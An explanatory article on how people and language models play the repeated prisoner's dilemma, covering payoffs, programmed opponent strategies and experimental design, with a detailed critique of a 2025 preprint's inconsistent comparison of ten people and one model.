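# Comparing how people and language models adapt in repeated cooperation games

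## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other.

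When the same two players play repeatedly, the game also shows how each responds to the other's behaviour. Researchers have studied how people play the repeated game for decades, and more recently how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play it. A few have begun to compare the two directly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports how quickly ten people and one model adjusted to an opponent that changed its behaviour mid-game.

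### One round

Four payoffs define the game. The usual values, shown below, are the points scored by the player whose moves are listed on the left.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward (R), temptation (T), punishment (P) and the "sucker's" payoff (S). They can be any four numbers that satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

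The first condition creates the dilemma. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Game theorists call defection dominant because it earns more whatever the opponent does. But two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by switching to cooperation alone, because a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0.

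The second condition matters only in games with several rounds, where it ensures that players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, taking turns earns each player 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

### Many rounds, and how they end

Defection still scores higher in any single round, but in a repeated game a move can also change what the opponent does later. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects forever. Compared with steady cooperation, defecting against this opponent gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every round that follows (1 instead of 3). Whether defecting raises the player's total depends on how many rounds follow, and therefore on how the game ends.

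Some experimenters announce the number of rounds. If there are ten, nothing comes after round ten, so the one-round argument applies there and both players should defect. If both foresee this, nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other reasons the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a slight doubt about that can make frequent cooperation rational.

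Actual players mostly don't follow the full argument, though many stop cooperating in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts typical human cooperation in a known final round at 10 to 20 per cent. Affonso also had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games, including prisoner's dilemmas, and the results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then fell to zero.

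The other method is a continuation probability: after each round there is a fixed chance, p, that another round follows. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and the average number of rounds is the sum of these:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the average game lasts 1 / 0.05, or 20 rounds. One game in twenty ends after its first round, about half are over by round 14, and more than a third go past round 20. The chance of continuing is the same in round 30 as in round 1, so a player who has reached round 30 can still expect 20 rounds, counting that one. Players never know in advance which round will be the last, so they cannot reason backwards from it.

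The same calculation applies to the bargain above. Always cooperating with the unforgiving opponent earns 3 / (1 − p) on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + p / (1 − p), so cooperating earns more when p is above 0.5. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this case with people, using payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, which give the same threshold. They told participants which rule the computer followed and what p was. In their university laboratory, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at p = 0.1 to 76 per cent at p = 0.7. People do respond to the expected length of the game, but theory predicts that cooperation will jump from nobody to everybody once p passes 0.5.

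The number of rounds varies widely between experiments. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a continuation probability of 0.80, which gives 5 rounds on average. *The Memory Curse* (2026) used 0.99 for its model players, which gives an average of 100. Singh and colleagues announced 50 rounds in one setting and used a continuation probability of 0.95 in the other.

### Five programmed opponents

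To learn how a player responds, experimenters need to control the opponent's behaviour. They usually use a fixed-strategy opponent, a program that follows one rule for the whole game, though its moves may depend on the player's. Five such rules are common.

- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the player altogether.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move.
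- *Grim trigger* is the unforgiving opponent described above: it cooperates until the player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.
- *Win-stay-lose-shift* starts by cooperating. It repeats its own last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and changes it if the move earned 1 or 0. In other words, it cooperates after any round in which both sides moved alike.

The table shows what each does against a player who cooperates once, defects twice and then goes back to cooperating (C for cooperate, D for defect).

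| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player** | C | D | D | C | C | C | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | 22 |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C | C | 15 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | 9 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C | C | 18 |

Six rounds of plain cooperation would have earned 18 points against each of these except always defect. The two defections gained the player 4 points against one opponent, lost 9 against another and made no difference against a third. If the player had defected only in round 2, tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation in round 4. Win-stay-lose-shift would have kept defecting until the player defected a second time, because its rule is to keep any move that earns 5 points a round.

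These rules also roughly describe how people play. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) chose eight rules for *Nicer Than Humans*, including these five, because earlier experiments had found that such rules describe more than 75 per cent of human play.

Most programmed opponents in use today go back to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, publishing the results in 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports the first, in which 14 programs, sent in mainly by game theorists from five disciplines, all played one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, whose surviving code amounts to a single instruction to repeat the opponent's previous move. It won again in the second tournament, in a field of 63, even though the entrants had seen the first results.

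That double victory gave tit-for-tat an exaggerated reputation as the best way to play. How well a strategy does depends on which other strategies it plays against. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the old programs running and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions, but when they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, it was no longer among the top 16.

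This rerun used the Axelrod library, a free collection of strategies written in Python. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) introduced it with 135 strategies in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, partly because researchers had often described their programs too vaguely for anyone else to rebuild them. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) counted more than 200 in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Experimenters who want to use grim trigger, which the library lists as "Grudger", can now all run the same tested code.

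### How a language model plays

A language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Software then draws one of those pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. To have a model play a game, researchers write a second program to act as referee. In each round, the referee sends the model a text, called the prompt, that contains the rules and the moves so far. The referee then reads the model's move from the reply and works out the points.

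Affonso's prompts start with the rules, including the number of rounds and the payoffs written out in sentences. The history follows, with one entry per round, and the prompt ends with the question of which option to choose. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for the two moves. The referee draws the letters at random for each game and shuffles the order of the options in each round, so that a bias toward one letter or toward the first option is not mistaken for cooperation.

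Other studies prompt the models differently. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" in its prompt, gives a 70 per cent chance of another round and asks for a one-word answer on its own line. *The Memory Curse* includes only the most recent rounds in its prompt and asks for brief reasoning before the move. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) asked several small open models for a single letter, B or Y. They discarded any other reply and asked again until they got one of the two letters.

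In setups like these, the model usually carries nothing over from one round to the next. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which concerns a different cooperation game, states that each round is a separate request with no memory of earlier ones. A model can retaliate in round 8 for a defection in round 7 only because the prompt for round 8 includes a line about round 7. The model itself does not change during the game, so "adapting" here means responding differently to a longer history.

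It is also worth checking that the model can read that history. Fontana and colleagues quizzed the models of 2024 on the payoffs, who had played what in a given round, and the running totals. On most types of question, the models answered between 80 and 100 per cent correctly. Llama 2 did much worse on totals when it had to add them up itself, so the researchers put the totals in the prompt.

Software draws a language model's reply at random, so the same prompt can produce cooperation one time and defection the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured its effect in another two-choice game, matching pennies, using the share of replies to an identical prompt that gave the model's less common answer. Between a low temperature and the highest one the study kept, that share rose from 9 to 31 per cent for Qwen3.8, but only from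 1.5 to 7 per cent for Gemma 4.

A single game therefore shows only one of the many ways a model could have played. Researchers collect many runs, where a run is one complete game under one prompt and one random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). Fontana and colleagues repeated each game 100 times, and Singh and colleagues 20 times. Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a game. The service that ran the models for *Cooperation Without Adaptation* accepted a seed but did not guarantee the same text twice.

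### How a person plays

In a laboratory experiment, a person reads instructions, then in each round picks a move on a screen and sees the other player's move and both players' points. In Anwar and Georgalos's study, 234 participants played seven of these repeated games in a row, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, against either the language model GPT-5.2 or another participant. A person playing the seventh game remembers the first six without being given a record of them.

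Experimenters decide how much to tell people about their opponent. Duffy and colleagues explained the computer's rule in full. They describe a 1978 experiment in which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan told people that their opponent was programmed but not which strategy it would use.

Experimenters pay human players according to the points they score, so a careless move costs them money. Gao and Raffo copied their payoffs from an experiment that did this, but did not convert points into money, on the grounds that a model needs no incentive to play. Instead, their prompt told the models to maximise their total points.

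### What "adapts better" could mean

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds and then, without warning, defects for the remaining ten. One player cooperates in every round. Another cooperates through round 11, sees the defection and defects from round 12 on. Over the last ten rounds, the first player earns nothing and the second earns 9 points. If one is a person and the other a language model, which has adapted better depends on whether adaptation is measured by reaction speed, earnings or cooperation.

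## The 2025 experiment with ten people and one language model

On 5 September 2025, Singh and two other Microsoft researchers posted a preprint about how language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wanted to know how well models do against programmed strategies and one another, how models respond when an opponent suddenly changes its behaviour, and whether people respond better. To answer the last question, they had ten people and one model play similar opponents, and they reported adaptation speed, cooperation and payoff for both.

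The preprint is therefore a natural starting point for comparing people with models, but it is hard to use because the researchers contradict themselves on the main result. They write in one place that models adapt at least as well as people, and in another that models adapt worse.

### The tournament

The work began with a tournament in the style of Axelrod's, in which models played 240 programmed strategies. The strategies very likely came from the Axelrod library, although the researchers credit the collection to a 2023 paper by F. Guo on GPT in game theory experiments. In *Axelrod Documentation*, Knight (2021) counted 237 strategies in the library, and the preprint's graphs use the library's names, such as "First by Grofman" and "First by Tullock". In Axelrod-Python, the library's source code, "First by" marks an entry in Axelrod's first tournament. Grofman's entry cooperates after any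 round in which both players made the same move, and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7. Tullock's cooperates for the first 11 rounds, then cooperates 10 per cent less often than its opponent did over the previous ten rounds.

The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. According to the prompt, the model was "playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma game against an opponent", would see the history of all previous rounds, and should pick either "cooperate" or "defect". The preprint shows only the first few words of the payoff list that followed. The model received the earlier rounds as previous messages in a chat.

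The researchers knew that the prompt's wording could sway the model, and they give the example of a prompt that calls defecting a great strategy. So they tried several wordings in a pilot study and kept the most consistent one. They don't report the other wordings or how much play differed between them. Choosing the most consistent wording may make the model look steadier than it would under an arbitrary prompt.

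Games either lasted 50 announced rounds or had a 0.95 probability of continuing after each round. With 20 runs per pairing, there were 4,800 games per model in each setting.

In the abstract, Singh and colleagues report that the models did as well as the best-known programmed strategies and sometimes better. The models often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and moved towards defection against opponents that defected often. Their lead grew steadily over the rounds, though more slowly against strategies that adapt to the player. The preprint contains no ranking, so readers can't see which strategies the models beat or by how much.

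The only summary figure, an "average advantage of 12.6 wins per round", is hard to interpret. Two players can produce at most one winner per round, and the scale for wins on the researchers' graph goes up to only about 20 over 600 rounds. The 12.6 may be a total across many pairings, but the researchers don't explain it.

Counting wins is a poor way to judge a player in this game. Axelrod ranked his entrants by points, and tit-for-tat came first even though it can never outscore its opponent. A model that cooperates with tit-for-tat for 49 rounds and defects in the fiftieth wins by 152 points to 147. In a small example tournament from Knight, the always-defect strategy beat all three of its opponents and tit-for-tat beat none.

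The researchers also describe the models as nice (meaning that a player cooperates in the first round), provocable (meaning that it answers defection with defection) and generous. But their only table of such traits covers 13 programmed strategies and no language models.

Some of the numbers in the table don't fit the strategies either. Tullock is listed with a cooperation rate of 1.2 per cent, but it cooperates in its first 11 rounds, which would be 22 per cent of a 50-round game. The rows may instead show how a model played against each strategy. If so, the 0 per cent listed for always defect means that the model defected from the first round, so its strategy wasn't nice.

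### A switch in the middle of the game

The second experiment used a single-switch opponent, a program that changes rules once, without announcement. The researchers plotted four kinds of switch: from cooperative to defecting, from defecting to cooperative, and from each of these to "competitive", which seems to mean an unpredictable mixture of both moves. They don't say which programs these labels refer to or in which round the switch happened.

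When a cooperative opponent started defecting, the model's cooperation rate immediately fell by about 20 per cent, then slowly recovered. It is unclear whether this means a fall from, say, 80 to 60 per cent or from 80 to 64. Singh and colleagues interpret the pattern as a response to betrayal, in which the model at first keeps cooperating, then learns that defecting now gives a higher payoff and slowly adjusts.

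That would be a good explanation for a curve that stays level for a few rounds and then falls. The reported curve falls immediately and then rises. After that first drop, the model cooperated more and more with an opponent that had switched to defection. Whether the model should return to its old level of cooperation depends on what the new opponent does.

After a switch from cooperative to competitive, the model's cooperation swung up and down by about 5 per cent, and the swings shrank over time. The researchers think the model was alternating between cautious cooperation and retaliation. They plot the other two switches but don't discuss them.

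Another graph has one line for each of 13 named strategies. According to the caption, the lines show how AI models recovered against those strategies, but in the text the researchers treat them as the behaviour of the strategies themselves. They write that Grofman's strategy recovers rapidly while Tullock's keeps declining, which they call slow or ineffective adjustment. Tullock's falling line could therefore mean either that his program failed to adjust or that a model sensibly stopped cooperating with it.

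The graphs also cover far more rounds than the games should have had. Two run to 500 or 600 rounds, and the two on switching follow play for 200 to 250 rounds after the switch. The fixed-length games had only 50 rounds, and with a continuation probability of 0.95, about one game in 27,000 would reach round 200. Either the researchers ran longer games that they don't describe, or "round" means something else on these graphs.

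### Ten people, three opponents

For the human part, Singh and colleagues recruited ten people through an online platform. Each person played against a fixed-strategy opponent as a baseline, a single-switch opponent like the one in the second experiment, and the AI model that had done best in the tournament. The researchers gave participants minimal instructions and no details of their opponents' strategies, because the model had no such details either.

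The table below gives all the results. The researchers define adaptation speed as the number of rounds to recover after the switch, so a lower number means faster adaptation. They define cooperation as the percentage of cooperative moves after the switch. Payoff is presumably the average number of points per round.

| Opponent | Player | Adaptation speed (rounds) | Cooperation rate (%) | Payoff |
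|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-strategy** | People | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | 4.12 ± 0.15 |
| **Fixed-strategy** | AI | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 3.9 | 4.25 ± 0.12 |
| **Single-switch** | People | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 4.8 | 3.76 ± 0.19 |
| **Single-switch** | AI | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8 ± 4.4 | 4.01 ± 0.15 |
| **AI** | People | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 5.0 | 3.95 ± 0.17 |

Against the single-switch opponent, the model recovered 1.7 rounds sooner than people, cooperated 4.5 percentage points more often and earned 0.25 points more. It also led on all three measures against the fixed-strategy opponent, but by less. All five payoffs are well above 3, the score for steady mutual cooperation, which is surprising for players who cooperated in most rounds.

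The reported adaptation times against fixed-strategy opponents, 3.2 rounds for people and 2.1 for the model, do not make sense as defined, because these opponents never switch and there is no change to recover from. The researchers may have counted rounds from the start of the game until play settled down. That would be a reasonable measure, but working out an unfamiliar opponent is a different task from noticing that a familiar one has changed. The 4.9 rounds reported against the AI opponent have the same problem, since it had no planned switch. Only the two single-switch rows compare how people and the model respond to a change.

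### Conflicting conclusions

Singh and colleagues write in the abstract that models respond to a switch within a few rounds, "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability". The table supports this, and in discussing it they write that people adapted more slowly than the model.

The introduction reports the opposite result, that the models "adapt slower than human players". One of the paper's three listed contributions is that models are worse than people at adapting to changes. The introduction also gives a figure, "24.5 rounds early change in strategy", but the sentence is too garbled to show whether the people or the models changed early.

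The figure of 24.5 doesn't fit the table however it is read, because the longest adaptation time there is 5.4 rounds. It hardly fits the experiment either. If the switch came halfway through a 50-round game, only 25 rounds remained, so a gap of 24.5 would require one side to adapt almost at once and the other to take until the end. The conflict may have arisen because the introduction describes earlier results that the researchers later replaced, but this is a guess.

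They also contradict their own table on cooperation. Directly below it, they write that people "maintained higher long-term cooperation rates after the switch", but the table shows 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model. Their conclusion goes further, suggesting that language models "often favor exploitative adjustments over sustained mutual benefit", which depends on people having cooperated more.

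The claim and the table could both be right if "long-term" refers to the last rounds of the game and the table covers all rounds after the switch. People could then have cooperated less at first and more later. But the preprint gives no separate figures for late rounds, and the figures it does give show the model cooperating more, so nothing in it supports the claim that people were more cooperative.

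### Missing details

Several of these puzzles would be easy to solve with a fuller description of the experiment. The most important gaps are these:

- The researchers don't name the model. They chose the best performer from their tournament, so they must have tested more than one, but they identify none of them and give no settings such as temperature. Nobody else can repeat the experiment with the same model or work out how far newer ones have moved on.
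- There is no row for AI against AI. Without one, the results of people against the AI opponent have no counterpart. Models did play each other in the tournament, so the researchers may have had the data.
- They don't explain "±". It could be a standard deviation, a standard error or something else, and the strength of the evidence depends on which. They also don't give the number of runs behind the model's two rows.
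- The opponents are a mystery. A "fixed-strategy opponent" could be tit-for-tat or always defect, and cooperating 80 per cent of the time is sensible against one and costly against the other. The number of rounds that people played is missing too.
- They don't reproduce the instructions that people read, or mention whether people earned money for their points. It is also unclear whether people knew that one opponent was an AI.
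- They don't give the order of the three games. Someone who met the single-switch opponent last had already practised in two games, whereas a language model normally starts each game afresh.

Together, these gaps prevent readers from checking whether the people and the model faced the same task, as the comparison requires. They don't mean that the results are wrong, and missing details are common in short preprints.

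### The checklist

The preprint ends with a form that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach to their papers. One question is whether an ethics board approved any research with human subjects. The answer is "not applicable", with the explanation "No human subjects were used for these research." A question about participants' instructions and pay has the same answer, without an explanation.

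Taken literally, this contradicts the account of ten human participants, but many of the other answers don't match the preprint either. One refers to limitations in Section 7, but the preprint ends at Section 5 and has no limitations section. Another cites Section 4.3 for details of computing resources and costs, but that section is about the ten people. Others mention a "train/test setup", although the researchers trained no model, and parallels between models' reasoning and theories from cognitive science, which the preprint doesn't discuss.

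Those answers do fit another paper. Two months later, the same three researchers and Ananya Singha posted *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha et al., 2025), a study of how models' written reasoning changes during training. It discusses limitations in Section 7, defines its metrics in Section 4.2 and draws parallels with human working memory, but it had no human participants. It also cites a web page consulted on 29 July 2025, so the researchers were probably already working on it before the game preprint appeared.

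The two papers share some references, including a review of research on working memory. The game preprint cites that review as a source on the opportunities for collaboration between people and AI, which is not the review's subject.

So the checklist is probably left over from a draft of the other paper. If it is, its statement about human subjects doesn't apply to the game experiment. It isn't evidence that the ten people were invented, but readers also can't learn from it whether an ethics board reviewed the study or what the participants agreed to.

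### Later versions

Singh and colleagues added the preprint to Microsoft's website on 18 September 2025, with no journal or conference listed. In April 2026, the abstract there still contained the phrase about rivalling or surpassing human adaptability. Singh and colleagues appear not to have posted a corrected version or publicly explained the inconsistencies.

The records of the individual games would settle most of the open questions, including who cooperated more in the late rounds. The preprint doesn't include them, and the checklist answer about access to data and code is still "TODO".

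## What counts as facing the same opponent

"The same opponent" can mean the same moves, the same rule or the same model. Singh and colleagues compare people and a model against the same kinds of programmed opponent. But most programs respond to the player, so two players can face identical programs and see very different moves. When the opponent is an AI, even the experimenter doesn't know in advance how it will respond.

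### Lists and rules

The simplest way to give every player the same opponent is to fix the opponent's moves in advance, so that everyone sees the same moves in the same order. The drawback is that players can't influence what the opponent does next, so defecting earns more in every round, just as it does in a one-round game. Researchers can use this method to test whether players notice this, but not whether they can build cooperation.

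Psychologists used many such lists in the 1960s and called them noncontingent strategies. *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (O'Grady, 1970) reviewed these experiments and described several in which people cooperated about equally with a mostly cooperative list and a mostly uncooperative one. In O'Grady's own experiment, 120 people played 150 rounds against either a list or a program that responded to them. They cooperated more with the responsive program.

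When the opponent follows a rule, players can influence its moves, but they no longer all see the same ones. For example, two players who both use tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat program will see different moves if the second player defects once by mistake in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 24 |
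| Program | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| **Second player** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | 23 |
| Program | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | |

From round 3 on, both players and the program follow the same rule, but the first player cooperates in every round and the second in only half of them. Anyone who saw only these cooperation rates would think the two players were very different. A person can make such a slip by pressing the wrong key, and a model can make one through an unlucky random draw.

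Giving players an opponent that follows the same rule is a fair way to compare how well they do, because any difference in how the opponent treats them follows from their own moves. An opponent that plays a fixed list of moves is better for studying how players respond to a defection, because everyone meets the defection in the same round. With a rule, players are certain to have the same history only in round 1.

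Some rules, such as Grofman's and Tullock's, also involve chance. Two players who make identical moves can see different replies from such a rule, unless the experimenter uses the same random numbers for both.

### A rule that players know

Duffy and colleagues removed almost all uncertainty about the opponent. They told participants that the computer played grim trigger, quizzed them on the rule, and displayed the computer's next move on the screen where participants chose their own. The researchers preferred grim trigger to tit-for-tat because it makes mistakes easier to identify. Cooperating after a defection only loses points against grim trigger, whereas against tit-for-tat it can be a sensible way to restore cooperation.

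With these payoffs, the best plan is to cooperate in every round if the continuation probability, p, is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below, because p stays the same throughout a game. A player who has already defected should keep defecting at any p.

Participants played 24 games, four at each of six values of p. Only 2 per cent of 100 students followed this plan throughout, as did 1 per cent of 149 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In a third group, students who played in person with mostly higher values of p, 3 per cent did.

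In the three groups, 52, 54 and 40 per cent of participants cooperated at least once after triggering permanent punishment, earning 15 points instead of 30 even though the screen showed that the computer was about to defect. Duffy and colleagues suggest that some were checking whether the display was right, or had defected by accident. But between 24 and 34 per cent of each group did so in three or more games, which is harder to explain that way.

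Another common mistake was to cooperate for a while and then defect, apparently as a bet that the game was about to end. This sometimes worked. In the first group, 19 per cent of students earned at least as much as the best plan would have earned in the same games, although only two students had followed that plan.

This design is useful for comparing people with models because the best move is known in every round, whatever the player has done before. The human benchmark also depends on which people are tested. At p = 0.1, where cooperating makes little sense, 26 per cent of the online workers cooperated in the first round, compared with 10 per cent of the students.

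Even here, players soon face different moves. A player who defects in round 1 faces defection for the rest of the game, while one who cooperates keeps a cooperative partner.

### Reformed sinners and lapsed saints

Researchers have used opponents that change their behaviour during a game for nearly as long as they have run the game in the laboratory. *"Reformed sinner" and "lapsed saint" strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Harford and Solomon, 1967) used two such opponents. The lapsed saint cooperates for three rounds and then plays tit-for-tat. The reformed sinner defects for three rounds, cooperates for three whatever the player does, and then plays tit-for-tat. Only the lapsed saint is strictly a single-switch opponent, because the reformed sinner changes twice.

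According to O'Grady, people cooperated more with the sinner than with the saint. Harford and Solomon thought this was because of the impressions players formed of each opponent, but they had not measured those impressions.

Two years later, they used the same two opponents to compare different kinds of player, much as Singh and colleagues do. They found that students were more sensitive to changes of strategy than patients with schizophrenia, and that the sinner was better at establishing trust with students. However, the students also differed from the patients in other ways, so illness may not explain these results. Comparisons between people and language models have the same problem, because the two differ in many ways.

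In *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oskamp (1971) reviewed the experiments with programmed opponents and concluded that people cooperated more when the opponent switched from low to high cooperation than when it switched from high to low. This is consistent with the success of the "reformed sinner" strategy.

Not every switch had an effect. O'Grady describes an experiment by Swingle and Coady in which the opponent either always cooperated or always defected for 50 rounds, then cooperated in 0, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of rounds. People defected at about the same high rate before and after the change. Defecting was the best response throughout, because the opponent's moves never depended on the player's, so the steady rate doesn't show that people failed to adapt.

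In an experiment by Sermat, the opponent's change of strategy did change the best response. The opponent always cooperated or always defected for 30 rounds, then cooperated conditionally for 200. People became steadily more cooperative after the switch, while a group that faced the conditional rule from the start did not. It is worth checking that a change gave players a reason to adapt before asking how fast they adapted.

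### Where players stand when the switch comes

Even when a switch in the opponent's strategy matters, it affects players differently depending on how they have played so far. Suppose an opponent always defects for ten rounds and then plays tit-for-tat for ten. One player soon learns that cooperating is pointless and defects from then on, while another cooperates in all 20 rounds.

When tit-for-tat takes over in round 11, it copies what each player did in round 10. The cooperator therefore gets cooperation immediately and earns 30 points over the last ten rounds. The defector gets more defection, sees no sign that anything has changed, and earns 10. By most measures the cooperator has adapted instantly, even though it never responded to anything. Defecting earned the defector more before the switch, but it also kept the defector from seeing that the opponent had changed.

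The reformed sinner avoids this trap. Its three rounds of unconditional cooperation make the change visible to everyone, including players who have been defecting.

When an opponent switches to a rule with a longer memory, the programmer must also decide whether moves made before the switch count. For example, if grim trigger takes over in round 11 and earlier defections count, a player who defected in round 4 will face permanent punishment from the moment of the switch, while a player who has always cooperated will start with a clean record. Two studies that both report a switch to grim trigger could therefore be using different opponents.

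Researchers can reduce these differences by having the program play a fixed list of moves for the first few rounds, so that every player has seen the same moves when the program's rule takes over. Players' own moves in those rounds will still differ, though, and a tit-for-tat program will begin by copying each player's last move.

Researchers can write all the opening rounds of a game into a language model's prompt, including moves attributed to the model. If the prompt is the model's only record of those rounds, the model can't check whether it made those moves. Researchers could show people a similar record, but people would know that they hadn't made the moves.

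Varying the round in which the switch happens makes its timing harder to predict. If it always comes in round 11, people who play several games can learn to expect it, while a model that starts each game afresh cannot. The choice of round can also affect the results by chance. The second player in the table above alternates between cooperating and defecting, so if the switch came one round later, that player would be at a different point in the cycle.

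Timing can also affect how people interpret a change. In an experiment by Komorita and Mechling that O'Grady describes, a cooperative opponent defected twice in a row, after either four or ten cooperative moves. Players were slowest to reconcile when the betrayal came after four moves and both the temptation to defect and the loss from being betrayed were high. One explanation was that four rounds were too few for players to be confident that the opponent was cooperative.

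Choosing the switch round at random spreads such effects evenly, provided that the choice does not depend on the player's moves and that people and models get the same set of rounds. In *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making* (Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues, 2022), both the game and the opponent's strategy could change at random, according to Duffy and colleagues. People strayed from the best response more often when the strategic situation was more complex. The difficulty of the rules before and after a switch therefore matters, as well as its timing.

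Players can still be in different positions when a randomly timed switch comes. Researchers can compare only players in the same state, such as those who reached the switch after three rounds of mutual cooperation, but this makes the sample smaller and less representative. If four out of ten people qualify, the result depends on those four, who are probably more cooperative than the rest. Researchers should therefore report this comparison alongside one that includes everybody.

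Alternatively, the rule can change between games, so that every player starts against the new rule with no moves on record. Pool and Grofman did this with 41 young people in West Germany in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. In each 100-round game, their program copied the player's last move with a probability of either 5/8 or 7/8, and otherwise did the opposite.

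The payoffs were 8, 5, 0 and −3 pfennigs, so defecting always gained 3 pfennigs at once. But cooperating raised the chance that the program would cooperate in the next round from 1 − q to q, and the program's cooperation was worth 8 pfennigs to the player. Cooperating was therefore better when

8 × (2q − 1) > 3

which means when q was above 11/16. One of the two programs fell just below this threshold and the other well above it.

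People adjusted in the right direction, but only partly. Among the 21 people whose program went from 5/8 to 7/8 between the first and second games, cooperation rose from 31.5 to 47.6 per cent. Among the 20 who met the programs in the opposite order, it fell from 42.2 to 25.8 per cent. This design suits people because they remember the first game. A model would need that game in its prompt to compare the second with it.

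Singh and colleagues do not report how people or the model played before the switch. The model may have recovered more quickly because it reacted faster, or because more of its games were in steady cooperation when the switch came.

### When the opponent adapts too

A programmed rule stays the same against every player, even if its moves differ, but an opponent that learns can itself change. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play at least 50 rounds against either another person or S++, a learning program that is not a language model (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*).

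S++ keeps a running figure for its expected payoff, starting at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If it earns less than this figure, it tries other strategies. As the figure falls, S++ becomes less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. The figure fell steadily in games with people but stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++. By the later rounds, people faced a less cooperative opponent than a copy of S++ would have, even though the program started out the same.

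A language model does not learn in this way during a game, but its moves depend on the history in its prompt. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games in ten. In games without chat, when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. GPT-5.2 then almost always retaliated, often until the end of the game. It cooperated steadily with people who never defected, but its play was close to grim trigger once a person had defected.

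Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which simple rules best described GPT-5.2's play. Without chat, tit-for-tat accounted for 90 per cent of it. When people could chat with the model once before each game, tit-for-tat accounted for 47 per cent and grim trigger for 43 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this shift to the different histories the model encountered rather than to a change in the model.

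### Four pairings

When both sides adapt, the result depends on how each responds to the other. To separate the player's contribution from the opponent's, researchers need both kinds of player to face both kinds of opponent. The table shows what remains unknown if any of these pairings is missing.

| | Against a person | Against a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's moves** | Whether people treat a model differently from one another | How people respond to a model's style of play |
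| **Model's moves** | How the model handles human mistakes and exploitation | Whether people do better or worse than a model would against the same opponent |

A single game between a person and a model provides data for two of these cells, because researchers can record both players' moves. The data for the other cells come from games between two people and games between two models.

A hypothetical example shows why all four pairings of people and models matter. Suppose people cooperate 30 per cent of the time with people and 50 per cent with models, while models cooperate 60 per cent of the time with people and 95 per cent with models. The difference between models and people is then 30 points against human opponents and 45 points against models. A researcher who compared only games between two people with games between two models would find a difference of 65 points, and could not tell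 how much came from the players and how much from their opponents.

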